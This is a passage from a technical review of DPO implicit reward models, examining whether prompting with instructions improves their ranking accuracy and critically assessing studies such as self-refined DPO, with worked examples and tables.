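Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an adjustable number, so that the network doesn't have to fit the whole reward on its own. They trained models on a general preference data set and tested them on *RewardBench 2*. Relative to the untrained model, accuracy rose by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3 0.6B, it fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. These tests compare the policy's own scores for the two responses without subtracting the reference model's, so they don't measure the implicit reward's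 accuracy.

An instruction might help with limited capacity, for a reason that their analysis makes fairly concrete. When training moves the weights only a short distance, the implicit reward is approximately

β × (gradient of log π_ref(y | x)) · (change in the weights)

The same approximation holds for the instructed reward, with π_ref(y | x, p) in place of π_ref(y | x). The change in the weights is the same, but the gradients differ because a small change in the weights can affect a response differently when the instruction is present. Suppose that in the example above, an instruction reversed and doubled the effect of θ on A. The same trained θ would then give A a reward of 2, B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, which is the correct order with the correct gaps. A different instruction could just as easily push A further down. So an instruction can change the ranking without new training,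 but limited capacity gives no reason to expect the change to be in the right direction.

### Queries that training never included

The formula for the ideal optimum only weakly constrains how a policy responds to instructions added after training. If no training query includes the instruction, the DPO loss doesn't depend on the probabilities the policy assigns to responses when the instruction is present. Two policies can therefore assign the same response probabilities for every query without the instruction, and so have the same loss, but rank responses in opposite orders once it is added.

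The proof assumes a table-like policy, and this assumption makes the plain reward perfect. Training such a policy would adjust the entries for plain queries and leave the entries for instructed queries at their starting values. The policy and the reference model would then be identical on every instructed query, so the instructed reward would be zero for every response and therefore useless.

Real models share their weights across inputs, so training on the ibuprofen question also changes the model's responses to the same question with "be honest and harmless" in front. The loss doesn't determine how much of the learned preference carries over. If the plain reward is perfect, the instructed reward can't be more accurate. If the plain reward is imperfect, the instructed one may be better or worse, and only measurement can show which.

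### Preferences that no single score can fit

A model with enough data and capacity can still fail to match people's choices, because some patterns of preference don't fit any reward. If each response has a score, the score differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues measure how far the log-odds of people's choices depart from this rule, and call the quantity triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A larger network can reduce the error from limited capacity but can't remove the error from triangle-curl.

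People's preferences can break the rule without contradicting each other. Suppose that 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under Bradley-Terry, 88% should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the order is still consistent, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

The problem is worse when preferences form a cycle. Suppose that 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, and that all three pairs are equally common. By symmetry, the DPO optimum gives all three the same reward, so its ranking accuracy is 50% if ties count as half. Ranking them A, B, C would predict 58% of the choices correctly, because it matches the majority preference on two of the three pairs. The reverse ranking would predict 42%.

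An instruction that broke the tie could therefore raise the accuracy or lower it. But no instruction can make the reward fit the cycle, because the instructed reward also gives each response a single number. Its differences sum to zero around every triangle, as the plain reward's do, so changing the wording only changes which pair the reward gets wrong.

### Annotators who used different criteria

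Patterns like these can arise when people judge by different standards and the data set doesn't record which standard each person used. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) studies this problem, which it calls hidden context. The context may be the type of annotator, the rubric they followed or the situation they had in mind.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to such data implicitly combines the different standards by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by its average share of wins in pairwise comparisons with the others.

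Suppose three responses answer the ibuprofen question. A is long and cautious, B is short with one clear warning, and C just says it's fine. Sixty percent of the annotators want caution and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want a quick answer and rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Cautious annotators (60%) | Hurried annotators (40%) | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | 60% choose A |
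| A and C | A | C | 60% choose A |
| B and C | B | B | 100% choose B |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. If all the pairs are equally common, the fitted reward ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. It predicts 67% of the individual choices correctly. Predicting the majority choice on each pair would be correct 73% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible for any method that uses only the query and the responses. A method that also used the type of annotator could predict every choice.

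This is the one place where written text could raise accuracy above the ceiling, because the text can specify which standard applies. "Prioritise safety over brevity" describes the cautious group's criterion, and a reward that responded to it correctly would rank A first for that group. If a single instruction is applied to everyone, the reward's accuracy against the pooled choices can't exceed 73%, whatever the instruction's content.

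An instruction added after training may not be able to separate the groups, because the pooled labels don't show which group made each choice. The same percentages could have come from a single population in which everyone wavered between the responses, so the model would have to connect the instruction with one group's choices through something it learned elsewhere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that the averaging can erase rare but important preferences, and a later request to respect them won't necessarily bring them back.

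The developer also has to choose what counts as an improvement. An instruction to prioritise safety might make the reward agree more with the cautious annotators and less with the hurried ones, and a safety benchmark would measure only the gain. If the developer knows which criterion each annotator used, it is better to add that criterion to the query before training. The loss then includes the instructed query, and the model can learn from the labels what the instruction should change.

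## How accurate trained implicit rewards are

If all annotators judge by the same criteria, an instruction can raise the accuracy of an implicit reward only where training has fallen short of the ideal optimum. Nobody can measure this shortfall directly, so researchers compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model of the kind used in RLHF. An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a query and response into a single score. It can be trained on the same preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss as DPO. If it then ranks new pairs more accurately than the implicit reward does, the training pairs contained information that the implicit reward did not capture.

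### The early comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each model on one of three preference data sets: Arena (votes by users of a chatbot comparison site), HH-RLHF (human choices between assistant replies) or UltraFeedback (choices by GPT-4). They tested it on held-out pairs from the same data set and on pairs from five others. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

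| Training data | Same data set, implicit | Same data set, explicit | Other data sets, implicit | Other data sets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On familiar data, explicit and implicit rewards are about equally accurate, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other data sets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, with an average lead of about 3 points.

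The change of data set affects accuracy more than the kind of reward does. It lowers accuracy by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit rewards. Disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older test sets to 60 to 70%, so an implicit reward at 63% may have only a few points left to gain.

A new data set changes both the queries and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately, using Gemma 2B. To change the queries, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, judged by the same labellers. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback queries but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model in both tests. Adding an instruction also changes the query, though much less than replacing a Reddit post with a news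 article.

One exception was Gemma 2B trained on Arena, whose implicit reward beat the explicit model by about 1 point on two of the other data sets and by 4 points on RewardBench (60.1% against 56.3%). When Gemma 2B was trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, its implicit reward did worse than the explicit model on RewardBench by 6 or 7 points. The Arena-trained implicit reward scored only 33% on RewardBench's Safety section, well below chance, which leaves plenty of room for an instruction such as "be harmless" to improve it. But the explicit model scored only 38%, so the low score was probably due mainly to the Arena data, not DPO.

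### How a reward can learn words instead of meanings

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the gap. They look at how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only the last layer.

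For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where h is the vector that the network computes from a query and a response. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. A new response that means the same as the preferred one therefore gains reward, even if the two have no words in common.

A model used as an implicit reward has a separate row of weights in its last layer for each token in the vocabulary. In an invented example with one-word responses, the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". Only the rows for "Yes" and "No" affect the difference between their log-probabilities, so training doesn't change the other rows. Here, training doubles the probability of "Yes", halves that of "No" and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The last column leaves out β.

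| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.32 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.37 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.03 | −1.06 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.37 |

The implicit reward is the same for "Sure" as for "Nope", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove for one-token responses that, under their assumptions, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens that never appeared in training stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if its vectors capture their meanings.

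With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie. Raising the probability of the preferred response changes the reward of a new response by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two tokens' contexts, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the trained context) − P(trained token in the new context) + overlap

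The overlap is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens, but tends to be negative for different tokens if each would be likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

In the example above the two contexts are the same, and the overlap is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. When training raises "Yes", the coefficient is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.36 = −0.44 for the synonym "Sure" and −0.1 − 0.5 + 0.36 = −0.24 for the opposite "Nope", so "Sure" loses more. Lowering "No" exactly offsets this difference, so the two words end up level. In longer responses the preferred and rejected texts create different contexts, so the two effects needn't balance, and a reworded good answer can fall below a reworded bad one.

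### Reworded responses

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues used queries that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, labelled as preferred, and four that disagree. The team trained both kinds of reward from four small language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds had perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, ranking the disagreeing response higher in almost every pair.

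A model can learn particular words unusually easily from only eight training responses. A second experiment trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, which consists of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For the reworded UltraFeedback test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

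| Training data | Test data | Implicit (%) | Explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same data set | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated responses | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| RewardMATH | Same data set | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

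The fifth row is the clearest evidence for the explanation. The subject is still mathematics, but the solutions have a different surface form, and the accuracy of the implicit rewards drops from near-perfect to little better than guessing.

In the third row, implicit rewards trained on general chat beat the explicit models by 10 points on mathematics and code, which complicates the earlier finding that implicit rewards generalise worse. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite on the mathematics and code in RewardBench's Reasoning section, where a Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 72% with its implicit reward and 83% as an explicit model. The two studies' results also differ on familiar UltraFeedback data, where the gap is about 2 points in one and 10 in the other. The studies used different base models and training settings, and either could explain the differences. DPO therefore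 has no fixed accuracy penalty that an instruction could be expected to remove.

### Does the reward suffer because the model must also write?

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because its policy also generates responses and checking a solution is often easier than producing one. If DPO had to teach the policy to write correct solutions before the implicit reward could identify them, explicit reward models would have an advantage on difficult tasks.

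Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can learn to rank responses correctly without the policy learning to generate correct ones. The implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the policy's total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the policy may succeed only about 148 times in a trillion, even when its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

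They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no valid cycles.

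Two other differences between the rewards also did not explain the gap. An explicit model usually uses only the representation of the finished response, while an implicit reward depends on the representation at every token. Explicit models kept their advantage when trained on all the intermediate representations, and also when the reference model was dropped from the implicit reward.

### What this implies for instructions

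Razin and colleagues changed the wording of responses, not queries, so their experiments don't test the effect of instructions. But an instruction affects the implicit reward through the same token probabilities. Adding "Be honest and harmless" might raise the implicit reward of responses that contain phrases such as "to be honest" or "please consult a professional", without raising it for an equally honest response in plainer words.

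A developer can check whether the reward depends on an instruction's wording or its meaning by rewording the instruction. If "be honest and harmless" raises the ranking accuracy but "tell the truth and avoid causing harm" doesn't, the reward probably depends on the wording. The developer can also paraphrase the responses while keeping the instruction fixed. A gain that depends on one phrasing of the instruction or the responses is unlikely to carry over to new data.

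### Small changes to queries and responses

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models with ten such changes. Five alter the query by adding quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five alter the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or both translating and restructuring it.

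They measure the model's confidence in the preferred response, σ(margin), before and after each change, instead of counting changes in rank order. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To see whether a drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and check how often the result is as large as the real one.

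On chat data, changes to the responses harmed the models more than changes to the query, and synonyms and translation caused the most widespread problems. Most of the models were explicit reward models, so dependence on surface wording is not unique to DPO. The only model labelled as DPO-based in the results, tulu-2-dpo-13b, was one of four with no significant loss of confidence under any change. Its largest effect size was 0.09, compared with 0.74 for an explicit 8B model on translated responses.

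This result looks better for DPO than the paraphrase experiments do, but it comes from one model, and stable confidence doesn't imply accuracy. A reward that gives most pairs a confidence near 50% has little confidence to lose. The audit also includes SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, marked with a symbol that the key doesn't explain. It had the largest drops of all 26 models on lengthened responses (0.77) and formatted ones (0.91). If it is also DPO-based, the audit's two DPO models are at opposite extremes. The scoring rule adds another uncertainty because, when no reference model is available, Zang and colleagues set its probability to 1, which turns the score into the policy's own log-probability.

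The random username is useful for testing instructions because it adds text to the query without describing a good response. It significantly reduced the confidence of several explicit models, with an effect size of up to 0.51, while the confidence of tulu-2-dpo-13b rose slightly. This is another reason to test an instruction against neutral text of the same length as well as no text.

### Accuracy within a response

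An implicit reward may rank whole responses reasonably well but score their parts poorly. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the token scores, and many sets of token scores have the same sum. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this makes token scores unreliable for judging the individual steps of a solution. A step may score highly because it shares the formatting of successful solutions, rather than because it is correct.

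Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains it differently. It averages the log-ratio over the first t tokens of a solution:

(β / t) × the sum of log(π / π_ref) over those tokens

Training raises this average at every t if the solution eventually reaches the right answer, and lowers it otherwise. The score of each unfinished solution then indicates how likely it is to succeed.

With Qwen3 0.6B, the DPO reward scored 27.8 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the wrong step in a solution, while the new reward scored 39.1. The gap was much smaller in choosing the best of several complete solutions, where the DPO reward scored 25.1% and the new reward 28.1%. The DPO reward was therefore weak mainly at judging individual steps. Since the new reward is also a log-ratio, this weakness comes from how DPO trains the ratio rather than from the ratio itself.

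This is a further reason not to judge an instruction by the words whose scores it changes, because a shift on the right word may come from an arbitrary division of credit. However, Qwen3 0.6B is a very small model by 2026 standards, and the comparisons by Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues stop at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how large these gaps are in much larger models.

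### Scoring the model's own responses

Implicit rewards have performed best on text written by the policy itself. Chen and colleagues, whose method retrains a model on pairs labelled by its own implicit reward, compared that reward with an explicit reward model trained from the same starting point on the same UltraFeedback pairs. On 500 pairs of the policy's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. Another explicit model, trained on 555,000 preference pairs, agreed 65.6% of the time.

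The test may favour the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from the method's first round, so each consists of the two responses that the length-corrected implicit reward scored furthest apart. A reward is usually more accurate on such pairs than on pairs with similar scores. With 500 pairs, the implicit reward's 4-point lead over the larger explicit model could also be due to chance. Even so, the result fits the pattern in the other studies, in which the implicit reward does best when the responses resemble text that its own model would produce.

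Without the correction for length, the responses with the highest reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen and colleagues suggest that length bias probably comes from annotators who prefer longer answers. But they show that the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback differ little in length on average, so the labels may not fully explain it. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 samples would exaggerate even a slight preference for length.

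To correct this, they subtracted α times the number of characters from each reward. They chose the α that brought the average difference in length between selected and rejected responses closest to zero, which required no new labels or extra training. With α = 0.023, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. They also replaced half of the new pairs with original ones. The Zephyr model started with a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 12.7%. The next table gives its scores after one round.

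| Length penalty | New pairs only (%) | Half original pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| α = 0.023 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| α = 0.046 | 14.4 | 14.9 |

The length penalty accounts for most of the first-round gain. With the penalty in place, adding original pairs makes almost no difference. But too strong a penalty is harmful. When training used only new pairs, doubling α cut the average response from 2,109 characters to 876 and removed most of the improvement.

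Lin and colleagues retrained Gemma 2B in a similar loop without a length penalty or original pairs. Its length-corrected score rose from 10.1% to 11.0% in the first round with labels from the implicit reward, and to 13.6% with labels from an explicit model. The missing additions help to explain the smaller gain, since the table shows that Chen and colleagues gained only 0.6 points without them. The raw reward was a weak source of labels in both studies, but a simple correction made it much more useful in Chen and colleagues' study.

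The corrected reward also did better than asking the same model to grade its own responses from 0 to 5. After two rounds, the grading method reached 14.1% with Zephyr and 21.8% with the Llama 3 model, about 6 or 7 points below the implicit reward. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds and warn that the process can collapse if the first round of DPO produces a poor reward.

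An instruction can easily affect length by accident. For example, adding "be concise" might raise the ranking accuracy only because it offsets the reward's bias towards long responses, which a penalty per character could also do. To find out whether an instruction contributes more than that, a developer should compare the instructed reward with a plain reward that includes a length penalty.

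## Using an instructed score to adjust the training loss

A developer can also compute an instructed reward during training and use it to decide how strongly to train on each preference pair. Yu and colleagues built self-refined DPO on this idea. It is the most direct attempt so far to refine the implicit reward with a prompt, and it needs no new labels. The prompt asks for an excellent answer, and the method uses the margin under that prompt to estimate how much better the preferred response is than the rejected one.

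### Requiring a larger margin for some pairs

An ordinary preference label records which response won, but not by how much. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a required lead, the offset, from the margin inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(margin − offset)

With a margin of 1 and no offset, the loss is 0.31. An offset of 1 raises it to 0.69, the same loss that a pair with no offset has before training makes any progress on it, so training keeps widening the margin. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each reward and choosing the response with the higher total. Amini and colleagues prove that σ(margin − offset) is then the probability that the preferred response's total exceeds the other's by more than the offset.

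The offset is a constant α times an increasing function of the difference between two quality scores, which come from outside the model and can be given by people or a classifier. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each review between 0 and 2, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference between the two scores. Reviews of opposite sentiment differ by between 1 and 2, so their offset lies between 0 and 0.69. Two positive reviews that score 1.9 and 1.8 have an offset of −2.3, which cuts the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.09 (leaving out β). In this experiment, the offset therefore did more to reduce the weight of near-ties than to increase the reward gap required for clear cases.

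An offset and a lower β can both move the policy further from the reference model, so a fair comparison has to vary β. Amini and colleagues trained models with both methods, using 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5, and sampled twice from each model. They then looked for the models that produced the most positive reviews for a given divergence from the reference model. The offset method accounted for all of these models with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and for 66% of them with 7,500. In a similar test on reducing toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but only 57% with 10,000.

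These are good results for the offset, but the same classifier supplied the offset, labelled the pairs and judged the output, so the method had more information about the test than DPO did. The results were weaker on summaries of Reddit posts, where the offset came from human ratings on a seven-point scale and β was 0.5 for both methods. At five levels of sampling randomness, GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries over DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. With 100 test posts at each level, only the 62% differs clearly from an even split.

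### The instructed margin as the offset

Most preference data sets have no quality scores, so Yu and colleagues look for the offset inside the model. Subtracting a multiple of the plain margin would only rescale β, so they put a prompt in front of the query. It asks for a response with a usefulness rating of 100 out of 100, adds that the response should be harmless, and explains that the scale runs from 1 to 100. Both the policy and the reference model receive the prompt, and the offset is λ times the instructed margin:

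Δ = β log(π(y_w | x, p) / π_ref(y_w | x, p)) − β log(π(y_l | x, p) / π_ref(y_l | x, p))

loss = −log σ(m − λΔ)

Here m is the plain margin and λ is a positive constant. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of pairs, computes m from the plain queries, runs both models again with the prompt in front of the queries to get Δ, and updates the policy. It holds Δ constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking Δ, which would make the policy worse at separating good responses from bad ones when the prompt is present.

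Ignoring the factor β, the offset changes a pair's weight in the gradient from σ(−m) to σ(λΔ − m). In an example with λ = 0.5, three pairs each have a plain margin of m = 1. Ordinary DPO gives each a weight of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27.

| Instructed margin Δ | Weight in self-refined DPO |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.12 |

Training puts more emphasis on pairs where the instructed reward strongly agrees with the label and less on pairs where it disagrees. This is useful when the disagreement comes from a labelling mistake, but if the instructed reward is wrong, the method neglects the pairs from which the model has most to learn.

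The offset also moves the point at which training settles. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first response, so the log-odds are 1. With unlimited labels and a fixed Δ that changes sign when the two responses swap places, the loss is lowest at

m = log-odds + λΔ

With Δ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the best plain margin is 2, a predicted preference of 88%. With Δ = −4, the best plain margin is −1, so the reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the ideal case where DPO would recover the true reward, the offset can therefore only distort it. Any benefit must come from real training conditions, where labels are few and noisy. The results of Amini and colleagues partly fit this, since the offset's advantage on toxicity was clearest with the smaller data sets.

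### The version for identity preference optimisation

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to IPO, whose loss pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). Self-refined IPO moves the target for each pair:

target = 1/(2β) + λΔ

Δ already contains a factor of β, so the change is smaller than it looks. With β = 0.1 and an instructed margin equal to the plain one, even λ = 1, the largest value tried, would raise the settled difference only from 5 to 5.56, which is also the target of ordinary IPO with β = 0.09.

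This target comes from an objective that adds λ times the instructed reward to IPO's usual goal, but the derivation drops a factor of 1/β. The extra term should be λΔ/β, not λΔ. The algorithm is still valid, because λ is a free constant and can be rescaled to correct the error, but with β = 0.1 the algorithm gives the instructed reward a tenth of the influence that the objective implies for the same λ. The derivation also treats the instructed reward as fixed, although it changes whenever the policy does.

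### What the theory establishes

The case for Δ assumes that the model can construct a reward that ranks every labelled pair correctly, and that adding the prompt doesn't change which response is better. Together, these assumptions imply that Δ is positive for every pair.

The first assumption requires the implicit reward to rank every pair correctly, but implicit rewards are far less accurate than that on general preference data. The assumption also fails at the start of training, when every margin is zero with or without the prompt, so the first step of self-refined DPO is the same as a step of DPO. Δ becomes informative only as training on plain queries carries over to instructed ones.

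Because both models receive the prompt, Δ leaves out any information about usefulness that the reference model already contained. This fits poorly with the method's motivation, which is that even fairly weak models have some ability to judge the quality of a response.

From the two assumptions, Yu and colleagues derive a corollary that compares two preference pairs for the same query. If the first pair's better response is better than the second's, and its worse response is worse than the second's, then the first pair has the larger Δ. For example, a pair with true rewards of 4 and 1 must have a larger Δ than a pair with true rewards of 3 and 2.

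It doesn't cover gaps that overlap or lie apart. Consider four responses with these invented rewards:

| Response | True reward | Instructed reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.0 |
| B | 5 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 3.0 |
| D | 3 | 1.0 |

The instructed reward ranks all four responses correctly, so both assumptions hold. The true gap is 5 between A and B and 1 between C and D, but Δ is 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Training would therefore require a lead four times as large for the pair with the smaller difference in quality. Four responses with different rewards can form two pairs in three ways, and in only one of these does one pair's gap lie inside the other's.

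Preference data sets usually contain one pair per query, so there is seldom a second pair to which the corollary could apply. The method must determine whether a pair about painkillers should have a larger margin than a pair about holiday plans, but the theory does not restrict how Δ compares across queries. The corollary also gives no reason to prefer the instructed margin to the plain one. Its proof uses only the order of the responses, so it holds for any reward that ranks them correctly, with or without a prompt.

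### Results

The first experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a language model with no previous instruction training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained it on the preference pairs separately with DPO, IPO and each of the two self-refined methods. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' answers on MT-Bench, which has two-turn conversations, and Vicuna-Bench, which has single questions.

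| Comparison | MT-Bench: win / tie / lose (%) | Vicuna-Bench: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-refined DPO against DPO | 45.62 / 33.76 / 20.62 | 63.75 / 13.75 / 22.50 |
| Self-refined IPO against IPO | 38.75 / 25.00 / 26.25 | 60.00 / 8.75 / 31.25 |
| Self-refined DPO against IPO | 42.50 / 21.25 / 36.25 | 66.25 / 11.50 / 26.25 |
| Self-refined IPO against DPO | 38.61 / 28.89 / 32.50 | 61.25 / 5.00 / 33.75 |

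The MT-Bench percentages in the first row match 73 wins, 54 ties and 33 losses in 160 judgements. The choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain the gap between wins and losses, although another training run might give a different result.

Two entries contain errors. The MT-Bench figures for self-refined IPO against IPO add up to 90%, and the Vicuna-Bench figures for self-refined DPO against IPO add up to 104%. Changing the ties to 35% and 7.5%, respectively, would make both sums 100%, but the errors could instead be in the wins or losses.

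The second experiment started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback for preference training. The tests were six standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and resistance to popular falsehoods.

| Benchmark | DPO | Self-refined DPO | IPO | Self-refined IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 63.05 | 65.27 | 61.86 | 62.46 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.30 | 60.30 | 46.03 | 47.87 |
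| WinoGrande | 78.53 | 80.82 | 79.24 | 79.32 |
| GSM8K | 31.01 | 33.36 | 35.91 | 39.80 |
| HellaSwag | 84.89 | 85.52 | 82.80 | 83.15 |
| MMLU | 61.44 | 61.63 | 61.55 | 61.80 |
| Average | 63.04 | 64.48 | 61.23 | 62.40 |

Both self-refined methods improved on their counterparts on all six benchmarks. This consistency is some evidence that the refinement helps, but most of the gains are small, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accounts for more than half of the total gain for IPO. The benchmarks also measure whether a model gets answers right, not whether its reward matches people's preferences.

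Yu and colleagues came closest to testing the reward when they correlated each trained model's plain log-ratio margin with the difference between the two responses' GPT-4 scores, using 200 pairs from UltraFeedback. The correlation was 0.26 for self-refined DPO and 0.21 for DPO, and 0.13 for self-refined IPO and 0.11 for IPO. All four are low. With 200 pairs, a correlation of 0.21 has a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.34, so the 0.05 difference between the DPO models is weak evidence of an improvement. Accounting for the fact that both models were measured on the same pairs could narrow the uncertainty, but would require the individual margins.

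Training on HH-RLHF took 20.8 GPU hours instead of 16.8, or about 24% longer, because both models had to process every pair a second time with the prompt.

### Order, size and the strength of training

On the HH-RLHF training pairs, the prompt made little difference to ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward. The plain reward's accuracy was about the same with self-refined DPO as with ordinary DPO. If the method improved the reward there, it changed the size of the margins rather than their signs. That would fit its purpose, since an offset is meant to convey how much better a response is.

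The instructed reward was also about as accurate as the plain one. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the prompt leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but two rewards with similar accuracy can disagree on individual pairs. If each ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, they may agree on all 100 or disagree on as many as 60. The accuracies would also match if the prompt had almost no effect and Δ nearly equalled m, in which case the method would be DPO with a different β. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the two margins pair by pair.

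A change of β is a serious rival explanation because of how Yu and colleagues tuned the methods. They set β to 0.1 throughout, for fairness, and chose λ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 using the first 50 pairs of the HH-RLHF test set. If Δ equals the plain margin, the first three values of λ correspond to ordinary DPO with β = 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. In that case, they tried several training strengths for the self-refined method but only one for the baseline. The win rate rose with λ and then fell, and λ = 0 gave the worst result. Either useful information from the prompt or a baseline β that was too high could produce this pattern.

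Yu and colleagues report lower average margins for both self-refined methods, which doesn't fit either explanation. A positive Δ increases a pair's weight and raises the margin at which training settles, so self-refined DPO should produce wider margins. They present the lower margins as a benefit, because training no longer enlarges every gap, but don't explain how subtracting a positive quantity could lower them. Lowering β in ordinary DPO should also widen the log-ratio margins that they measured.

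Perhaps Δ was negative on average, even though the instructed reward ranked about as many pairs correctly as the plain one did. A minority of large negative values would be enough. Their optimiser is another possible explanation, because they normalised the gradients, which removes any overall increase in the pairs' weights. That alone shouldn't reverse the prediction. For a step of fixed length, the average margin grows fastest when all pairs have equal weight, and an offset that rises with the plain margin generally brings the weights closer to equal. The paper's training metrics are the plain margin, the plain accuracy and the instructed accuracy. They don't include the average of Δ, which would have shown whether the offset behaved as the theory requires.

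### The missing controls

Even if the gain is real, the comparison with DPO at a single β can't show that it comes from asking for a useful response. Yu and colleagues used one wording and no irrelevant prompt. It is doubtful how much "100 out of 100" means to Pythia 2.8B in the first place, because its preference training used dialogues rather than responses with numerical ratings. Several cheap experiments would narrow down the cause:

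| Change to the experiment | What it would mean if the gain remained |
|---|---|
| Drop Δ and tune β as carefully as λ | The method mainly adjusts the strength of training |
| Use the same offset for every pair | Wider margins help, but differences between pairs don't matter |
| Shuffle the values of Δ among the pairs | The spread of offsets matters, but not which pair gets which |
| Use an unrelated prompt of the same length | The request for usefulness is not the cause |
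| Ask for a rating of 1 out of 100 | The model isn't responding to the requested level of quality |

The last two would give the most direct evidence on whether written text can improve the reward. They require no new data, only another training run with a different string before the query. A further run with a paraphrased prompt would show how much the result depends on the wording.

### Offsets without a prompt

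Yu and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024, and no one appears to have independently replicated its results. Later work has mostly kept a different margin for each pair but dropped the prompt.

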